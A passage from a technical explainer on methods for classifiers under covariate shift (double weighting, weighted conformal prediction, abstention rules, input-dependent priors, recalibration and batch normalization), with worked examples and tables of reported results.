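The rule for choosing D did reasonably well, with errors never more than two percentage points above those of the best fixed value. But with 0-1 loss, always setting D to 100 would have given an equal or lower error in all 21 scenarios. Large values of D are supposed to make estimates more precise but reduce confidence. Classification error does not measure the lost confidence, so a study of log loss might find a different best value.

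### Later work

Independent tests of double weighting are still scarce. *A Unified View of Double-Weighting for Marginal Distribution Shift* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2025), by the method's originators, extends the approach to label shift, in which the share of each label changes but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. When training data come from several sources, the extended method gives each source its own weights and calculates them jointly. The paper again reports larger effective sample sizes and better classification in synthetic and empirical experiments.

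*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduces large training weights in another way. Its method first learns a short summary of the input that keeps the information about the label, then weights the training data by the estimated density ratio of the summaries. Each summary's weight is the average of the original weights over all training inputs with that summary, which removes variation unrelated to the label.

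The gain can be large when most of the shift is irrelevant to the label. If only one of the ten shifted variables in the earlier example affects the label, and the summary keeps just that variable, the effective sample size rises from about n/22,000 to 0.37n. Unlike double weighting, this approach does not require less confident predictions.

The method has to find such a summary from training labels, and a summary that discards relevant information can break the covariate shift assumption. It also keeps importance weighting's support condition, so it doesn't help where training examples are missing. Jiao and colleagues report the highest average accuracy among four variants of their procedure on six datasets. On a set of image tasks with pretrained networks, the method was less accurate than MCD, an existing adaptation method, in five of six comparisons. They did not compare it with double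 weighting.

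## Other ways to signal uncertainty on shifted inputs

The RBA classifier and double weighting signal uncertainty by moving probabilities towards uniform. A developer could instead let the classifier return several possible labels or decline to answer, or correct the confidence of an already trained classifier. Some of these alternatives depend on the density ratio as much as RBA does.

### Sets of labels from a weighted quantile

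Conformal prediction turns the output of any classifier into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The developer holds back some labelled examples, called calibration examples, and gives each a score that is higher the worse the classifier's prediction, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than a threshold, which for 90% is roughly the 90th percentile of the calibration scores.

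The ordinary method assumes that the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended it to covariate shift by weighting the percentile. Imagine that someone shuffles the n calibration examples together with the test example. Without a shift, each of them is equally likely to be the test example. Under covariate shift, the probability that it is the i-th one is

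β(xᵢ) / (β(x₁) + … + β(xₙ) + β(x)),

where x is the test input. The method gives each calibration score this share. The rest belongs to the test example, whose score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares add up to 90%.

If β is exact and the training distribution covers the test distribution, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, for any classifier and any number of calibration examples. RBA's guarantee instead limits the average log loss, and it requires accurate feature averages as well as an exact ratio.

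In the hospital example, older patients have a training weight of 3 and younger patients have a weight of 0.6. Suppose the calibration data contains two older and ten younger patients, and the new patient is older.

| Score | Patients | Weight | Cumulative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.40 | nine younger | 0.6 each | 5.4 |
| 0.50 | one older | 3 | 8.4 |
| 0.60 | one younger | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.85 | one older | 3 | 12.0 |
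| infinite | the new patient | 3 | 15.0 |

For a frequency of 75%, the cumulative weight has to reach 11.25, so the threshold is 0.85. Without weights, the threshold would be 0.50, the tenth of thirteen equally weighted scores. If the classifier gives the new patient a 30% chance of side effects, "side effects" has a score of 0.7 and "no side effects" a score of 0.3. The unweighted set contains only "no side effects", while the weighted set contains both labels.

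For a frequency of 90%, the cumulative weight has to reach 13.5, but the calibration examples have a total weight of only 12. The threshold is then infinite, so the set contains both labels whatever the classifier predicts. This satisfies the guarantee but gives no information about which label is correct.

In general, this happens at the 90% level when the test input's own share of the total weight exceeds 10%, meaning β(x) is more than a ninth of the total calibration weight. In the example with two normal distributions centred on 0 and 1, 100 calibration examples have a total weight of about 100, so the limit is about 11. The 2.8% of test inputs above x = 2.9 exceed it. With 1,000 calibration examples, only about one in 80,000 test inputs exceeds the limit. More data therefore make these sets more informative, whereas RBA's α(x) does not change with the amount of data. With ten shifted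 variables, however, more than half of test inputs would typically exceed the limit even with 1,000 calibration examples.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. The task was to predict a number, so the method produced an interval instead of a set of labels. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%.

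| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Not shifted | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true ratio | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated ratio | Shifted | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between repetitions with weighting under shift than it did without a shift. Tibshirani and colleagues attributed this to the smaller effective sample size, because an unweighted method given that many examples varied by almost the same amount. Estimating the ratio with logistic regression or with random forests (averages of many decision trees) gave 91.0% coverage in both cases. The test was favourable because it had only five input variables and logistic regression could represent the true ratio exactly. The random forests sometimes gave a test input a probability of exactly 1 of coming from the test data, which makes β infinite, so the researchers limited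 the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

The ratio can be easier to estimate if the developer knows where the shift comes from. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of genetic measurements whose distribution changes only because the mix of ancestries changes. The ratio for all the measurements then equals the ratio for ancestry alone. RBA could use the same simplification. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that covariate shift must still hold and the ratio must still be exact or well approximated.

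The 90% is also an average over test inputs, so in the hospital example the sets could miss the true label more often for older patients and less often for younger ones. Tibshirani and colleagues cite a proof that this cannot be fully fixed when inputs are continuous, because any method that guaranteed 90% coverage at almost every input, for every possible distribution, would have to return intervals of infinite average length.

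### Anomaly detection with little data

The test input's own weight causes a different problem in anomaly detection, where a program has to flag unusual inputs. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, studied the weighted conformal version. It gives each test input a p-value, which is the weighted share of calibration scores at least as high as its own, counting the input itself. Even the most extreme input therefore has a p-value of at least

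β(x) / (β(x₁) + … + β(xₙ) + β(x)).

This is the same share that makes a set of labels uninformative. Here, it can prevent the program from raising any alarm.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to limit false alarms. With a target of 10% false alarms, it raises R alarms among m test inputs only if R of them have p-values of at most 0.1 × R/m. One of the paper's datasets, WDBC, had 178 training examples and 92 test examples, of which about five were anomalies. With equal weights, the lowest possible p-value is 1/179, so the procedure raises either no alarms or at least six. If the anomalies have five times the average weight, the lowest p-value is 5/183, and the procedure raises either no alarms or at least 26.

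Randomizing the p-value can bring it below this floor, but an unlucky draw may then cause the test to miss an anomaly. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the weighted calibration scores and use the area under the curve beyond the test score as the p-value. The table shows the share of anomalies that each method detected on WDBC, averaged over 20 random splits. The weighted methods used a procedure related to Benjamini–Hochberg.

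| p-value | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 0% |
| Randomized | 44% | 9% |
| Smoothed | 39% | 35% |

The smoothed version recovers most of the lost detections, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. Its average false alarm rate was 9.5% on WDBC and 11.2% on a larger dataset of satellite images, against a target of 10%. On Musk, which had 1,482 training examples, every method found every anomaly.

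The researchers split each dataset at random, so the normal test examples should have followed the training distribution. The table therefore shows how much weighting hurts performance when there is little shift to correct, but not how well it controls false alarms when the shift is real.

### Predicting only where the samples overlap

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) combines conformal prediction with training weights from kernel mean matching. Its selective version also gives each test input a weight between 0 and 1, much as double weighting does. It then keeps only the test inputs with large enough weights, recalculates the training weights for those, and returns no prediction set for the others.

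They tested this on five collections of molecules, with labels such as toxic or non-toxic. The test set was the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each collection. The table shows the average gap between coverage and its target, in percentage points, across targets from 50% to 90%. CoDrugKDE is an earlier method that divides one density estimate by another, here based on eight variables.

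| Dataset | No weights | Domain classifier | CoDrugKDE | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that the selective version cut the average error by 55% compared with CoDrugKDE. Kernel mean matching without selection cut it by only 19%, so most of the gain came from leaving molecules out. The selective version kept about half of the test molecules, presumably the more familiar ones, while the other methods had to cover them all. Scoring every method on the same half would show how much of the gain comes from better weights. On BBB-Martins, coverage was still 21 points off target among the molecules the selective version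 kept.

The HIV results show that weighting with a poor ratio can be worse than not weighting at all. Weights from a domain classifier raised the error from 18.5 to 29.7 points.

This method also gives up part of the original guarantee. It leaves the test input's own weight out of the calculation, so a heavily weighted input no longer receives every label automatically. Laghuvarapu and colleagues instead prove a bound on the coverage error that depends on how well the weighted samples match and on the effective sample size. At 95% confidence, the sample-size term is about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. The calibration sets had between 305 and 6,169 molecules, so even with equal weights this term alone would range from 36 percentage points for the smallest set to 8 for the largest. The bound indicates what good weights should achieve, but it is too loose to certify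 the results in the table.

### Declining to answer

A worst-case argument similar to RBA's gives a rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Let c(x) be the unknown cost of relying on the classifier at input x. The developer knows only that this cost is never negative and averages at most 1 over the training distribution. Declining costs a fixed amount k, such as the price of asking a doctor.

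Suppose that the system answers at input x with probability π(x), and that the developer wants the expected test cost of its answers to be at most d. The worst case puts the whole cost on one input, where c(x) = 1/p_tr(x). The expected test cost is then π(x) p_te(x) / p_tr(x). Keeping this below d at every input requires π(x) ≤ d α(x), so the rule that answers as often as possible is

π(x) = min(1, d α(x)).

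Double weighting uses the same formula for its test weight, with d in place of C. It multiplies the score by this number, whereas the abstention rule uses the number as the probability of answering.

The total expected cost is at most

d + k E_te[max(0, 1 − d α(x))].

The first term covers wrong answers and the second covers refusals. For continuous distributions and k above 1, differentiating shows that the total is lowest when a fraction 1/k of training inputs have β(x) above d.

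For the two normal distributions and k = 20, this gives d = 3.14. The system always answers below x = 1.64, and at x = 3 it answers 26% of the time. Overall, it answers about 90% of test inputs, and its expected loss is at most 5.2. Always declining would give a loss of 20, and the loss from always answering has no upper limit because β(x) is unbounded. With ten shifted variables, the system answers only about 13% of test inputs and the limit on its expected loss rises to 18.7, only slightly better than always declining.

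The guarantee requires an exact density ratio, and it assumes that the expected loss from relying on the classifier at a given input is the same at test time as in training. That assumption would fail if the label rule changed. The abstention rule also does not use what the classifier has learned about the labels, so it declines to answer on unfamiliar inputs even when the learned pattern extends to them. Irrelevant differences can also trigger abstention. If every input includes a date and all test dates are later than all training dates, α is 0 for every test input and the system never answers. RBA would assign equal probability to every label for the same reason.

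Another drawback is that the system chooses at random whether to answer, so it sometimes answers even when the input is very unfamiliar. This keeps the average loss low but does little to protect the person who receives that answer.

### A prior that depends on the test input

A Bayesian classifier starts with a prior distribution over its parameters θ and updates it with the training labels to get a posterior. It then averages predictions over the posterior instead of using a single value of θ. In the standard version, a new input without its label does not change the posterior, however unusual the input is. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) make the prior depend on the training inputs and on the new input x*.

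For two labels, their prior is proportional to the product of

P(y = 1 | x, θ) · P(y = 0 | x, θ)

over all the training inputs and x*. Each factor is largest when the classifier gives both labels a probability of 0.5. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary examples at each input, one with each label. A score of 0 at x* gives a factor of 0.25, and a score of 6 gives 0.0025, so the prior favours parameters that are uncertain at x* by about 100 to 1. Where the training labels settle the prediction, they outweigh the imaginary pair at x*. Where they do not, the pair pulls the prediction towards 0.5.

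Slavutsky and Blei illustrate this with a logistic regression in which one of two variables has the same value throughout the training data. Many combinations of that variable's coefficient and the constant term therefore fit the training labels equally well, but they give different predictions for an input where the variable has a new value. The prior then favours the combinations that give less certain predictions for that input.

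Used literally, this prior would make predictions too cautious, because the imaginary examples at the training inputs outnumber the real ones two to one. A classifier with only a constant to fit, trained on data with 80% "+" labels, would predict "+" with a probability near 60%. In their experiments, Slavutsky and Blei weighted the term that keeps the posterior close to the prior by between 0.001 and 0.01. The small weight avoids the excess caution but also weakens the effect of the imaginary pair at x*.

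Calculating a separate posterior for each test input x* would be slow, so a neural network learns to approximate it from x* and a summary of the training data. The network is trained without test data, using many small random samples from the training set. Some of these samples differ from the full set by chance, so they can stand in for possible shifts.

Slavutsky and Blei prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the true test distribution, provided that training inputs occur in every region where test inputs do. With inputs sorted into ten regions, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, their proof requires more than 10²² samples, while the experiments used 10 to 30. When training and test inputs barely overlap, resampling cannot produce inputs like the test inputs, and the network has to extrapolate.

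One synthetic experiment tested this kind of gap. Inputs ranged from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed all training examples between 0.3 and 0.7, a range that contains 26% of test inputs. The table compares their method with three others that base uncertainty on how far an input is from the training data.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Input-dependent prior | 90.0% | 0.011 |
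| DUL | 90.0% | 0.018 |
| DUE | 88.0% | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 84.4% | 0.099 |

The true label probabilities followed a logistic curve across the gap, so a model fitted to data on both sides could predict them correctly there. With an exact ratio, RBA would have predicted 0.5 throughout the gap, although the true probability of label 1 rises from 0.12 to 0.88 there.

The researchers tested their method on real data in six image classification experiments, which used blurred or low-contrast pictures and photographs of faces, and in three regression tasks. The method had the highest accuracy in all six image experiments and the lowest or a comparable error in regression. The researchers did not report calibration for any of these tasks, so the evidence for better uncertainty estimates comes from synthetic data.

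### Recalibration with weighted examples

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores by a constant. Developers usually choose this constant using held-out training data, so it can be wrong after a shift. A remedy proposed in 2020 weights each held-out example by the density ratio β(x). It needs this ratio and labelled training data, but no test labels.

Take the earlier classifier that reported 0.8 for two groups of patients with true rates of 0.9 and 0.7. The second group's share rose from half to 90%, so the training weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and the weighted rate is

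0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.7 = 0.72.

Dividing the scores by 1.47 lowers the reported probability from 0.8 to 0.72, which is correct on average for the new population but still too low for the first group and too high for the second. A single temperature cannot identify unfamiliar inputs, whereas α(x) lowers confidence more for some inputs than for others.

Weighted recalibration fits only one number, the temperature, so it can work with a smaller effective sample size than importance weighting, which fits a whole classifier. When the samples barely overlap, though, a few held-out examples determine the temperature, and regions with no training examples have no influence on it. Weighted recalibration may also share a problem with the conformal method tested on HIV, which weighted held-out labelled examples by a domain classifier's estimate of the ratio and had larger errors as a result.

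### Normalizing with the test batch

Prediction-time batch normalization, another method from 2020, changes the features inside a neural network. Many networks use batch normalization, which subtracts the mean of each internal feature and divides by its standard deviation. A deployed network normally uses the means and standard deviations from training. This method recalculates them from the current batch of test inputs, without labels or a density ratio.

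Normalizing a feature with the test batch's mean and standard deviation, instead of those from training, can undo a distortion that affects all inputs alike. Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a darker camera halves every value. An image that would have had a value of 7 now has 3.5. With the training statistics, its normalized value is −0.75. The darker batch has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the batch statistics give 1, the same as for the original image.

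Recalculating the mean can also damage a classifier that was correct. In the example with two normal distributions, suppose the true score is 2x and the classifier has learned it exactly. Recalculating the mean subtracts 1 from every test input, which lowers the probability of "+" from 0.88 to 0.50 at x = 1 and from 0.50 to 0.12 at x = 0. Under covariate shift the label probabilities at each input do not change, so the original predictions were still correct. The method suits changes in how inputs are measured but can do harm when the population itself changes.

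The prediction for one patient also depends on who else is in the batch, just as an RBA prediction depends on the assumed test population. If a feature separates two labels and the batch contains only one of them, subtracting the batch mean removes much of the signal. The method has no guarantee on the loss, and it does not lower confidence when training and test inputs barely overlap. It makes their features look alike, which may hide the shift from the rest of the network.

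### Which methods share the density ratio

| Method | Ratio it relies on | Result when training and test inputs barely overlap |
|---|---|---|
| RBA | α | Nearly uniform probabilities |
| Weighted conformal prediction | β | Sets that often contain every label |
| Selective kernel mean matching | Weights that stand in for β | No set for the inputs it leaves out |
| Abstention rule | α | Mostly refusals |
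| Weighted recalibration | β | A temperature based on a few examples |
| Input-dependent prior | None | Depends on how the network extrapolates |
| Prediction-time batch normalization | None | No warning |

The methods that rely on the ratio can fail together. Suppose the developer underestimates β, and so overestimates α, in a region where the classifier performs badly. RBA's predictions there are then too confident, the abstention rule accepts too many of the classifier's predictions, and weighted conformal prediction gives too little weight to the high scores from that region, so its sets are too small. Adding conformal sets to an RBA classifier therefore provides little independent protection if both use the same estimate. Kernel mean matching does not estimate the densities, but it must infer the same weights from the same two samples.

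Errors in the ratio do not affect the input-dependent prior or prediction-time batch normalization. The prior can also handle a single input from an unknown population, for which RBA has no ratio to use. However, RBA's guarantee on test loss no longer holds when the ratio is wrong, and neither method has a guarantee that could replace it.
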